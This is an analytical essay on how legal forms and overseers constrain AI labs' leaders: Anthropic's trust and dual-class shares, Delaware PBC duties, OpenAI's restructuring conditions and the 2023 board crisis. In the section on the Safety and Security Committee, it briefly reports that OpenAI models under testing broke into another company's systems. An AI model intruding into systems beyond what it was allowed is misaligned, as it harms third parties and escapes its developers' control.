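Overseers also need to know how dangerous the model is. If the expected harm is 4 but the leaders report it as 3, overseers who give harm a weight of 3 count it as 9 instead of 12 and allow a launch worth 10. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, found this weakness in OpenAI's procedures at the time. The chief executive chose the members of the internal group that assessed risk, and the board relied on that group in deciding whether to overrule the chief executive.

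Caputo proposes that labs copy independent agencies such as the US Federal Reserve. Its leaders serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can't dismiss them without cause. A lab's board would confirm appointments to the safety teams and protect their members from dismissal, and the members' pay would come from a fund that didn't depend on the lab's growth. Caputo accepts that this would slow decisions and use resources that the lab could have spent on delivering AI's benefits.

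Anthropic's trustees have a broader right to information than most stockholders do. According to Morley and colleagues, they can request whatever is reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, but the company may refuse to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. The right's usefulness still depends on the trustees knowing what to ask for, and they serve one-year terms.

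A legal form can also protect leaders who are already cautious from a lab's investors. Suppose leaders who give harm a weight of 2 are considering a launch with a gain of 7 and an expected harm of 4. They count the harm as 8, so they would rather wait. But investors may fire them for waiting, and keeping their jobs is worth 3 to them. Launching is now worth 10 to them, so they launch. If the legal form stops investors from firing them, they wait. The form then makes the lab more cautious without changing how its leaders weigh harm and without anyone vetoing the launch.

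Hart and Zingales describe how investors could apply this pressure even if many of them have scruples. A bidder offers a high price for a company, planning to make it more profitable by dropping its social commitments. Each small shareholder knows that one vote won't decide the outcome, so even those who dislike the plan take the money. Directors who see this coming drop the commitments first, to keep control. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift" and suggest defenses that include shares with unequal votes and boards like those of charitable foundations. Anthropic has versions of both. It has also issued shares with no votes, mainly to strategic business partners, according to its filing.

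*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* accepts that pressure for profit is a danger but argues that the labs have protected themselves against the wrong people. Employees and suppliers with a large stake in future profits can push for profit just as hard as stockholders. Voting rules don't stop employees from threatening to quit, and a lab can't easily replace scarce researchers or a provider of computing power. OpenAI's staff and Microsoft used this kind of power in November 2023, when they pressed for Altman's return.

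This problem also occurs outside AI. In *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, Glaeser (2002) found significant signs that elite workers had captured hospitals, museums, universities and churches, though all still performed their basic missions reasonably well. At an AI lab, powerful employees could push for or against restraint. Researchers may want their shares to rise, but they may also refuse to work on a launch they consider reckless.

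**A veto can restrain leaders without being used.** Leaders who expect overseers to block a plan may change it before they propose it. In the earlier example, the full launch has a gain of 10 and an expected harm of 4, so leaders who give harm a weight of 2 value it at 10 − 8 = 2. Offering the model only to firms that defend computer networks has a gain of 3.5 and an expected harm of 1, which the leaders value at 3.5 − 2 = 1.5. On their own, they would choose the full launch. Overseers who give harm a weight of 3 would block the full launch, which they value at 10 − 12 = −2, but allow the restricted one, which they value at 3.5 − 3 = 0.5. The leaders therefore propose the restricted launch and the overseers approve it, so the minutes record no disagreement.

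Anthropic makes a similar case for its trust. The company expected trustees to ensure that leaders had an incentive to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks, rather than put launching first above everything else. It did not expect them to intervene in everyday decisions. Directors are supposed to make better decisions because they know they answer to the trust.

Overseers' power to veto a release may restrain a lab even if they never use it, but only if the lab's leaders believe the overseers would say no. This effect is plausible but hard to test, because a veto that has no influence may also go unused. If leaders do fear a veto, there should be other evidence, such as plans that became more cautious after the overseers gained their power, or drafts in which managers discuss what the overseers would accept. Outsiders rarely see such documents.

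### Why a self-interested founder might choose a nonprofit

The discussion so far has covered how legal form affects conduct without explaining why founders choose that form. In *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) use an economic model to explain both. They ask why anyone would start a nonprofit, which can't pay its profits to the people who control it, and conclude that even a completely self-interested founder may want to start one.

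In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a founder chooses between an ordinary company and a nonprofit, sells a product, and only then decides how good to make it. Customers can't sue over poor quality because a court couldn't verify it. One of their examples is nursing homes, where sedatives are a cheap way to keep residents calm. They cite evidence that for-profit homes used more sedatives than nonprofit homes. At an AI lab, the hidden quality could be how hard the staff look for dangerous abilities before a launch.

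The founder of an ordinary company keeps any money saved by cutting quality. The founder of a nonprofit can spend it only on perks, such as better offices or longer vacations, and a dollar of perks is worth only a fraction $d$ of a dollar in cash. Both founders also suffer a personal loss $b$ for each unit by which quality falls short of an ideal level. That loss may come from concern for customers or just from a damaged reputation.

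Let $c(q)$ be the cost of producing quality $q$. The founder of an ordinary company improves the product until one more unit of quality would cost $b$. The founder of a nonprofit gives up only perks to pay for quality, and so continues until one more unit would cost $b/d$:

$$c'(q_f) = b \qquad c'(q_n) = b/d$$

Here $q_f$ is quality at the for-profit company and $q_n$ is quality at the nonprofit. Since $d$ is less than 1 and each extra unit of quality costs more than the last, $q_n$ is higher than $q_f$. The same founder makes a better product under the nonprofit form because the founder earns less by cutting corners.

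Customers understand this and will pay a nonprofit more. They pay $P = z - m(q^* - q)$, where $z$ is the price of a product of ideal quality $q^*$, and $m$ is how much they value each unit of quality. In an invented example with $c(q) = q^2/2$, $b = 1$, $d = 0.5$, $q^* = 3$ and $z = 16$, the founder would provide a quality of 1 when running an ordinary company and 2 when running a nonprofit.

If customers value quality at $m = 6$, they pay the ordinary company 4 and the nonprofit 10. The ordinary company spends 0.5 on quality and its founder bears a personal cost of 2, which leaves 1.5. The nonprofit spends 2 on quality and has 8 left for perks, which are worth 4 to the founder. After a personal cost of 1, the founder is left with 3 and so chooses the nonprofit. If customers care less about quality, with $m = 2$, the founder gets 9.5 from the ordinary company and 5 from the nonprofit, and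 so chooses the company.

At $m = 5$ this founder is indifferent between the two. A founder who cares a little more about quality chooses the nonprofit, and one who cares a little less chooses the company:

| Founder's personal cost $b$ | Quality as an ordinary company | Quality as a nonprofit | Founder's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | Ordinary company |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | Nonprofit |

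An outsider sees quality of 2.4 at the nonprofit and 0.8 at the company, a gap of 1.6. If both founders had run ordinary companies, the gap would have been 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, which is the part due to selection. The other 1.2 comes from the nonprofit form, which raises the more caring founder's quality from 1.2 to 2.4. Different numbers would give different shares, but the example shows that even good evidence of why founders chose a form can't by itself show that the form has no effect, because caring founders can be more likely to choose the nonprofit and still behave better under it than they otherwise would.

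Glaeser and Shleifer allow that a founder whom everyone already trusts has less need of a nonprofit, because such a founder can charge high prices through an ordinary company. They suggest that Mother Teresa could presumably have assured everyone of her commitment to good care even if she had run a for-profit firm.

The comparison with AI labs is loose. In the economic model, customers pay for hidden quality because poor quality hurts them, but a dangerous AI model could harm many people who never bought access to it. Glaeser and Shleifer extend the argument to employees and donors. That version fits better, since OpenAI began with donations and used its mission to recruit researchers. Their model also implies that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit, because its founder would have to give up too much cash. That is a bad sign for nonprofit control of AI labs if they become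 as profitable as their investors hope.

The promise to customers also fails if the founder can collect their money and then turn the nonprofit into an ordinary company. Glaeser and Shleifer thought American law restricted such conversions enough to make the promise fairly credible, despite some abuses. A PBC makes no such promise, because it can pay out profits like any other company. Anthropic's trustees are closer to another device that Glaeser and Shleifer discuss, a board whose members gain nothing when the firm saves money by cutting quality.

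Even if a legal form improves hidden quality, researchers may struggle to detect the improvement. Glaeser and Shleifer point out that quality a court can't verify may also be hard for an economist to measure, and that this may be why some studies found no difference in quality between for-profit and nonprofit hospitals. Differences in the quality of labs' safety testing could be hard to detect for the same reason.

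### Binding successors and later selves

Founders who completely trust themselves now may still worry about their successors and their own future judgment. Someone who would have refused a risky launch when the company had 50 employees may feel differently when it has thousands, a public share price and a rival about to overtake it. This gradual change in what a person cares about is often called value drift.

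Suppose a lab's leaders give harm a weight of 3, and each year there is a 10% chance that they will change their minds or be replaced, and the weight will fall to 2. The chance that this happens within ten years is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. A trust that also gives harm a weight of 3 constrains today's leaders very little, because it would block only launches they would refuse anyway, and it protects the public if the leaders' weight falls. But there is a 73% chance ($0.9^3$) that the leaders' weight will stay the same for three years, in which case the trust will have nothing to correct during that time.

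One can therefore admire Anthropic's current leaders, accept that the trust may have changed few of their decisions so far, and still think it matters. On this view, the trust is meant for a time when the company has more money at stake and less scrupulous people in charge. That possibility also gives cautious founders a reason to design a strong trust.

Anthropic's stated reasons for phasing in the trust's powers fit this argument. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that a young company often works best with streamlined governance, and that checks and balances become more important as it matures and its effects on society grow. Anthropic also wanted time to correct mistakes in what it called an experiment, and said it wasn't ready to recommend the design to others.

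KSL reports that once most of the co-founders have left and their Class F share no longer exists, Anthropic's board will split into three groups of similar size, whose members serve three-year terms. Companies once commonly staggered their boards this way to resist hostile takeovers, because a buyer can't replace all the directors at once. Even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the trust's special shares, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

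These plans protect the public only if the overseers stay cautious after the founders have gone, and trustees can become less cautious too. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave, but thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research suggesting that companies owned by foundations do well when the foundation's directors think of themselves as "virtual owners", and argues that trustees with one-year terms are unlikely to see themselves that way. If trustees with a weight of 3 choose successors with a weight of 2, the trust will keep its legal powers but stop blocking the launches it was set up to block.

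Sincere overseers may also get things wrong. Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, criticize OpenAI and Anthropic for letting "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much profit to sacrifice. They argue that only one company had tried this before, the former Unilever subsidiary Ben & Jerry's, and that its guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. One ice cream company is weak evidence of what will happen at an AI lab. But the succession argument assumes that overseers will judge danger better than the leaders they overrule, and choosing them for their commitment doesn't guarantee that.

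### What a public benefit corporation must do

PBC status alone can't protect the public from a founder's careless successor. Delaware law requires a PBC's board to balance the three interests, so on paper directors must consider the public. But under the same law, directors owe no duty to people simply because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct, so the public can't sue directors for failing to balance those interests.

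Stockholders can sue if they own enough of the company. They need at least 2% of its shares or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares if that is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported before Anthropic's share offering, 2% would be worth $30 billion. The listing made it much easier to qualify, and a safety charity with a wealthy donor could now buy enough stock to sue, if it met the other conditions.

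A stockholder suit over an unsafe release would probably lose. The court would apply the same lenient standard to directors who release a model as to directors who hold one back. Owning stock in the company doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest, so directors who expect to get rich from a launch may still count as disinterested. Most stockholders with $2 million at stake would also rather sue over a lost sale than over an unsafe release.

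A PBC must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The board sets the objectives and the standards for measuring success, and the law doesn't require the company to publish the report or have anyone else check it. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Ortutay that people immersed in Silicon Valley may not ask the right questions about what benefits the public. Gadinis was more hopeful about the effects of going public. He expects investors and others to ask Anthropic many questions, and thinks the pressure to answer them could be as powerful as the other mechanisms in its corporate structure.

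PBC status thus helps leaders who want to be cautious but does very little to stop those who don't. This objection applies less to trusts and nonprofit parents, because trustees can replace directors and OpenAI's committee can halt a launch without going to court.

A nonprofit parent also has an outside enforcer that a PBC lacks. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that a state's attorney general can usually sue a nonprofit's directors for neglecting their duties, including their duty to the charity's purpose. A public official can therefore act for the people affected by OpenAI's decisions, but would have to learn of a dangerous launch in time and be willing to challenge one of the world's most valuable companies.

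## Whether overseers hold powers the founders cannot take back

Overseers can make a lab more cautious than its founders want only if the founders can't dismiss them, ignore them or rewrite their powers when the two sides disagree. In the earlier examples, a launch that the overseers blocked stayed blocked. Suppose instead that the leaders can push it through at a cost $K$, which might include bad publicity, resignations and a lawsuit. They overrule the block when the launch is worth more to them than that:

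$$G - w_L H > K$$

The launch that the overseers blocked earlier was worth 2 to the leaders, so they accept the decision if overruling it would lose them 5. A launch four times as big, with a gain of 40 and an expected harm of 16, is worth 8 to them. If the overseers block that one, the leaders accept the loss of 5 and launch anyway. When founders lose only a fixed amount by taking back the overseers' powers, those powers will hold in small disputes and fail in the biggest ones, where the public has most at stake.

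### Who decides on a contested release

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. Some of its safety staff want two more months of testing, and Dario Amodei wants to launch. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, uses the company's filings and policies to work out what would happen. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team first analyzes whether the model could help attackers. The company then applies its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing the risks of powerful models. Under those rules, the dispute would be settled by Amodei, as chief executive, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the company's Risk Report and its plan for the model are adequate.

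The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) get a vote in one situation. Anthropic may argue that its model adds relatively little risk because other developers' systems already make that risk unavoidable. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on this argument, both the board and the LTBT must explicitly approve the Risk Report. This gives the trustees a veto they can use without removing anyone, because the model can't go ahead if they do nothing.

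A veto also makes sense here, since "our rivals are doing it anyway" is the most tempting argument in a race. But the trustees would have no vote if Amodei argued instead that Anthropic's own safeguards make the model safe, whatever rivals have released. Somebody has to judge which argument a Risk Report relies on, and Sharma asks who makes sure that the company gets the required approvals before it proceeds.

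If the trustees have no vote, the dispute can still go to the board, which has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL, the committee's members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Sharma describes the committee as helping to oversee safety and doesn't mention any power to stop a release on its own. Four of the full board's seven directors could order Amodei to wait, or replace him if he refused.

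The same dispute would start similarly at OpenAI. Under the Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, Sam Altman or his delegate decides whether to release a model after an internal Safety Advisory Group has assessed it. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can then demand more safeguards or halt the release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds. OpenAI confirmed this power in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement that allowed its restructuring to proceed.

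The memorandum also promises the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This could be stronger than a power to halt, because a company that needs approval normally has to wait for it. If the right covers each release, the company can't release a model while the committee is undecided. But Not For Private Gain (2026), in a September audit of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has published neither the contract that contains this right nor its interpretation of "safety and security". Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI needs the committee's consent to launch a model or can go ahead unless the committee objects.

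| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the model | Frontier Red Team, for help to cyberattackers | Safety Advisory Group |
| Decide whether to release it | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate |
| Approve the decision in advance | Board and LTBT, if the case relies heavily on risk from other developers | Possibly the SSC, under an unpublished contract |
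| Stop a release that management wants | The board, by overruling or replacing the chief executive | The SSC directly, or the board |
| Choose the directors | LTBT for four seats, founders for three | The Foundation's board for every seat |

The two boards would also apply different tests. Anthropic's directors have to weigh the mission against stockholders' returns. Under OpenAI's charter, as the memorandum describes it, directors deciding a safety or security question may consider only the mission. An Anthropic director could lawfully argue that a two-month delay would cost too much money, while an OpenAI director who relied on that argument would be breaking the charter. But an OpenAI director who wanted to launch could usually find a reason connected to the mission, such as the patients or scientists the model would help.

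### Who chooses Anthropic's directors and trustees

Shortly before Anthropic's share offering, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reviewed who elected each director under the company's charter. Common stockholders elected two directors, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Investors with preferred shares elected a third, Yasmin Razavi. The trust elected the other four.

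The Class F share has changed who controls the first three of those seats. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders keep the share's 50.1% of the vote even if they give away nearly all their other stock. No single founder controls that vote, because a majority of them must agree on how to cast it. If they can't, it is divided in the same proportions as the public stockholders' votes.

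The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* describes these as the first extra votes that Anthropic's leaders ever had, meant to insulate them from outside shareholders. The founders gained this power at the investors' expense, without changing the trust's control of its board seats. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the Class F share carries no vote on the directors whom the trust elects, and the trust generally has the authority to remove those directors as well as elect them. If the trust-elected directors Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan voted to delay a model, the founders could not use their 50.1% to fire them.

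The trust fills four of the seven board seats, but Sharma reports that one of those four requires additional approval, which makes the trust's majority less secure. If the founders must give that approval, the trustees can freely choose only three directors, a minority of the board.

A vacancy can have the same effect. When Anthropic appointed Narasimhan, it announced that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority of the board. The trust lost that majority when Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026, and loops found the seat still empty in early October. That left three directors from the trust and three from stockholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so Amodei would have won a dispute with the trust's directors. The trustees could have chosen a fourth director at any time, so the vacancy was hardly a plot by the founders. But the trustees probably would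 not have left the seat empty for more than four months if they had expected to need their majority soon.

The trustees, who choose their own successors, don't answer to stockholders. In October 2026 the trust had four members and one vacant seat. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chaired the trust. The others were Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

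None of these four made a career in AI safety research, as Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees, had, but they may be more independent of the founders than he was. Bernanke's reputation and income don't depend on what people at Anthropic think of him, while an AI safety researcher is likely to have friends and future employers there. But someone new to the subject has to rely on the company to explain how dangerous a model is. Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment in July and Stubbs joined in October, so half the trustees had served for less than six months when the company went public.

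Kevin Frazier, the Texas law professor, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He thought the founders' role in selecting the first trustees could help preserve the mission but also raised questions about the trustees' independence. The founders' influence should fade as trustees replace each other, although the trustees must consult the company, which gives its leaders a chance to object to each candidate.

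### Changing the trust and enforcing it

Founders who can't outvote the trust might try to abolish it. In 2023 Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* disclosed a "failsafe" that would let large enough majorities of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained more directors. The trust's independence therefore depended on the size of that majority, which the company did not publish.

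The charter that loops examined in October 2026 gave other stockholders no way to override the trust. It allowed the trust's special share to be converted into an ordinary one, which would end the trust's power to elect directors, but only if the trust and large majorities of several classes of stockholders agreed. Loops concluded that any way of dismantling the trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

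Anthropic published that agreement with its prospectus on October 26. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust, which implies that the founders can't do it alone.

The prospectus offers circumstantial support for this reading. Anthropic created another special class of stock, Class E, for employees other than the co-founders. These shares have no economic value and carry votes only on "certain limited matters", according to the prospectus's cover page, which doesn't list them. Changing the trust may well be one of these matters, since it is hard to see why Anthropic would otherwise create a share with no economic value just for its staff. The strength of the override depends on how many employees have to agree, whether other stockholders must agree too, and which of the trust's powers such a vote can change. Mowshowitz's summary covers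 none of these points. Stokel-Walker's account suggests the override would be hard to use, since any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties.

If Mowshowitz is right, the employees decide how well the trust is protected, so it would be strongest against founders who had lost the trust of their own staff and weakest in an honest disagreement about how dangerous a model is. If the founders stopped caring about safety and wanted to remove the trustees who objected, the many employees who joined Anthropic because of its mission might refuse to help. But if the founders were still popular and the trustees blocked a launch that most of the staff considered safe, employees' jobs, shares and loyalty would give them reason to side with the founders over a few part-time outsiders.

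The trust also needs someone who can go to court if others ignore its rules. According to Sharma, the trustees, the company, and the founders (through their Class F share) can enforce the trust agreement. Outside stockholders can do so only if they have held at least 10% of the voting power continuously for a year and stay above 10% until the case ends. The 10% calculation excludes the Class F share and any shares that trustees own.

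At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 10% of the company would be worth $150 billion. The actual threshold is somewhat lower, because nonvoting shares don't count towards it, but a safety charity could never reach it. So although a charity might be able to sue Anthropic's directors under the PBC law, it would have no claim under the trust agreement against trustees who neglect their duties.

The trustees' own right to sue matters more in a conflict with the founders. If Anthropic refused to seat a director the trustees had elected, they could sue without waiting for a friendly stockholder to do it. But if the founders and the trustees agree to let the trust do nothing, nobody outside the company is likely to act.

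Investors can apply pressure without votes. Anthropic has limited the formal power of its big investors, who once looked like the greatest threat to the trust. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Amazon and Google hold nonvoting shares and that Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%. But Rijo also found that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which could make a delay expensive for Anthropic even though Google has no vote.

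Sharma argues that a power to pause is of little use unless the company can afford to use it, and suggests that boards work out the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve any launch. Anthropic could afford such a delay. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so even losing a whole quarter's revenue would use up only about 13% of the cash. A real delay would cost much less, because customers would keep paying for the older models. But Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. It can pay those bills only if revenue keeps growing, so it will be under more pressure to launch than one would expect from its cash alone.

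### Whether the trust is powerless

In his 2024 essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI labs' safety practices, argued from the little Anthropic had then published that the trust might have no real power. Stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, but outsiders didn't know how many stockholders that would take. The company and some groups of stockholders could enforce the trust agreement, but outsiders couldn't read it.

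Anthropic has answered the complaint about secrecy, but slowly. On October 22, 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German translation, still described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. Four days later the agreement was public. Securities law requires a company to tell buyers of its stock a great deal about who controls it, so the timing suggests that the share offering prompted the disclosure more than a new commitment to openness did.

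The filings also settle most of the worry that outside investors could block Anthropic's mission. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported that warning from Harvard Law in June 2026. Anthropic now tells buyers of its Class A stock, the only kind on sale to the public, that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any stockholder vote. If a hedge fund that wanted faster launches bought every share on the market, the founders could still outvote it.

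This doesn't make the trust independent of all stockholders, because the founders are stockholders too. In 2024 one could imagine Amazon and Google overruling trustees whom the founders supported, but in late 2026 the founders, with help from their staff, are best placed to overrule the trustees. That is a harder test of whether Anthropic's legal form restrains its founders, and the filings make it more pressing because they show that the founders have more votes than when Stein-Perlman wrote.

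His point about enforcement has proved largely correct. The required stake is so large that trustees have little to fear from outsiders who think them too lax. The trust could have the power to go against Anthropic's leaders even if it has never done so.

Still, "powerless" is now too strong a word for a trust that can elect a majority of the board and must itself approve one narrow but important class of release decisions. Another critique, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the trust and board weak, opaque and open to investors' influence, and objects that at least one director chosen by the trust has shown no concern about threats to humanity's survival. Better legal powers can't answer that last objection, because trustees who choose directors for their business experience will get directors who think like businesspeople.

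### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could have gone to court to stop OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. California's attorney general agreed not to object if OpenAI accepted a list of conditions, and Delaware's published a similar list. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions.

Several provisions protect the Foundation's control over the company. The Foundation holds the company's Class N stock (unrelated to Anthropic's Class N shares), and while it does, only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell most of its assets or create other shares that can vote on directors. Even if somebody else dismissed a director, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

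The Foundation's board could give up its Class N stock, which would end most of these protections. But the Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in who controls the company or to any amendment that would significantly reduce its rights. It must also announce any material change to the SSC's authority in advance.

Notice is weaker than a veto, because an attorney general who disliked a change would have about three weeks to persuade OpenAI to drop it or prepare to challenge it. The agreement does help the state by sending disputes to a court in San Francisco, requiring the Foundation to pay for the state's experts, and preventing either side from ending the agreement without the other's written consent. Altman and his colleagues therefore can't cancel these terms on their own, even with the support of every OpenAI director.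 At Anthropic, by contrast, the parties who can realistically enforce the trust all belong to the arrangement they would be enforcing.

The protection has gaps. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had last updated its published release procedure, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, so the document mentioned neither the new PBC nor the SSC's power to stop a deployment. OpenAI wrote a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California and European law. Breaking this framework, rather than the first, can expose the company to penalties in California. The second framework is narrower, applies mostly to models that outsiders can use, and doesn't assign the Safety Advisory Group its role in judging risks.

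The SSC's remit covers the development of models as well as their release. This could matter because a power to halt launches cannot prevent damage that a model does before anyone proposes to launch it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was still testing had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

### Overseers who sit on both boards

The OpenAI Foundation's board appoints the company's board, but mostly the same people sit on both. Until September 2026, all but one of the Foundation's directors were also on the company's board. Most of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, are therefore supervising themselves. An independent Foundation would be a strong check on OpenAI's managers.

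Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that for directors with both roles "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The memorandum's remedy is annual training on their duties, which the company's own compliance officer provides with outside lawyers. Training might help directors who are confused about whom they serve, but it won't do much for those who understand their duties and still want the company to grow.

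The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the SSC. The agreement bars the committee's chair from sitting on the company's board, but lets the chair attend all board meetings and receive everything the directors receive. So Kolter hears what management tells the board without sharing responsibility for the company's profits. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told KPBS (2025) that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for Kolter's committee.

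The SSC's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to support them. The memorandum entitles the Foundation to use the company's employees and technology free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement between the two about what it needs. But borrowed employees still depend on the company for their careers. During the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part that "ensures safety". If the other directors see the Foundation the same way, the SSC will get its information, and perhaps its opinions, from the people it oversees.

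Both states required a second director who would serve only the Foundation. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) set the deadline at one year after the restructuring, in late October 2026. In July, OpenAI appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to the boards of both the Foundation and the company. Each also runs a company that is an OpenAI customer. In September, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He attends meetings of the company's board as an observer without a vote, which appears to satisfy the condition.

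The timing suggests that the state's condition influenced OpenAI's appointments. OpenAI had added two directors when it was free to put them on both boards, and it added one to the Foundation alone just before the deadline. But the condition didn't require a safety researcher, and the Foundation could have complied by choosing another executive. So although state officials were partly responsible for the vacancy, the choice of Christiano, who had earlier been one of Anthropic's first trustees, is evidence about the beliefs of the people who picked him.

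Two independent directors can't outvote the rest of the Foundation's board. Their influence depends mainly on the SSC, which Kolter chairs, and on their freedom to complain. If the other directors wanted to weaken the committee, they would have the votes to try, and it would be up to the attorney general to stop them.

### Whose beliefs the powers reflect

Anthropic's founders designed the trust that oversees them. If its trustees prevent a reckless launch, the founders' beliefs will have indirectly caused that restraint.

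OpenAI's case looks more useful for telling the two explanations apart, because officials who did not help found the lab shaped its legal form. Aprill judged the final terms stronger than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mainly have given out grants and had little meaningful control over the business. OpenAI's leaders would have accepted those proposals, so their beliefs alone can't explain the change.

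But OpenAI's own directors, not the state, created the power to halt a release, which is the power that matters most here. Stokel-Walker describes the memorandum as having given this authority to the SSC, but under the memorandum's text the committee "has and will continue to have" it. The nonprofit's board had defined the committee's role in a resolution of September 15, 2024, more than a year before the deal, and the approval right was to be "consistent with current practice". The directors may have feared dangerous models, or they may have wanted to restore confidence after the turmoil of November 2023. The resolution doesn't show which.

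The attorneys general made it harder for OpenAI's board to take back the powers it had given the Safety and Security Committee. Before October 2025, the board could have withdrawn them at its next meeting without telling anyone. Now it has to warn a state official first, and it has signed an agreement that the committee will keep its authority. If OpenAI's leaders wanted to be rid of the committee by 2027 and it still delayed a model, that would be much better evidence that the legal form restrains the lab than a delay in early 2025, when the directors could still have abolished the committee's powers.

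## Whether overseers have ever gone against a lab's leaders

There is no well-documented case of overseers stopping a finished model that a lab's leaders wanted to launch, which would be the clearest evidence for the constraint explanation. At Meta and SpaceX, hardly anyone could block a launch, because a director who kept refusing Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk would probably not stay a director for long. Overseers at Anthropic and OpenAI have powers of their own but work mostly in private, so trustees or committee members may have blocked a launch without the public hearing of it. Ellen Aprill, the tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies don't have to publish much about it.

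In the best-known open clash between a lab's overseers and its chief executive, OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned to the job within days.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

A nonprofit board of six people controlled OpenAI at the time. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Investors had not elected any of them. Even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat and no vote, so the board could dismiss the chief executive without consulting the investors who stood to lose money by it.

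On November 17, 2023, Sutskever and OpenAI's three outside directors fired Altman as chief executive. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" in his communications with them, but they gave no examples and didn't mention any model or launch.

Microsoft quickly offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take up the offer unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Sutskever signed it too, three days after voting to fire him. Many employees also had money at stake, since OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion. Altman returned four days after the firing, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

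Neither the staff nor Microsoft had any legal right to reverse the decision, but the staff could leave, with Microsoft's help, and take most of what made OpenAI valuable with them. In the earlier formula, $K$ was what leaders lost by overruling their overseers, whereas here the overseers stood to lose something by insisting on their decision. Suppose the directors thought that replacing Altman was worth 5 to the mission and that keeping OpenAI's staff together was worth 20. Once nearly everyone threatened to quit, insisting on the firing meant losing 20 to gain 5.

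The same directors might have prevailed on a smaller decision. Employees who would resign over the loss of a popular boss probably wouldn't resign over a two-month delay to a product. If departures and bad feeling over a halted launch had harmed the mission by only 2, a halt that helped it by 5 would have stood. The crisis is therefore a worse sign for overseers who must act by replacing people, as Anthropic's trustees mostly must, than for a committee that can stop a single launch.

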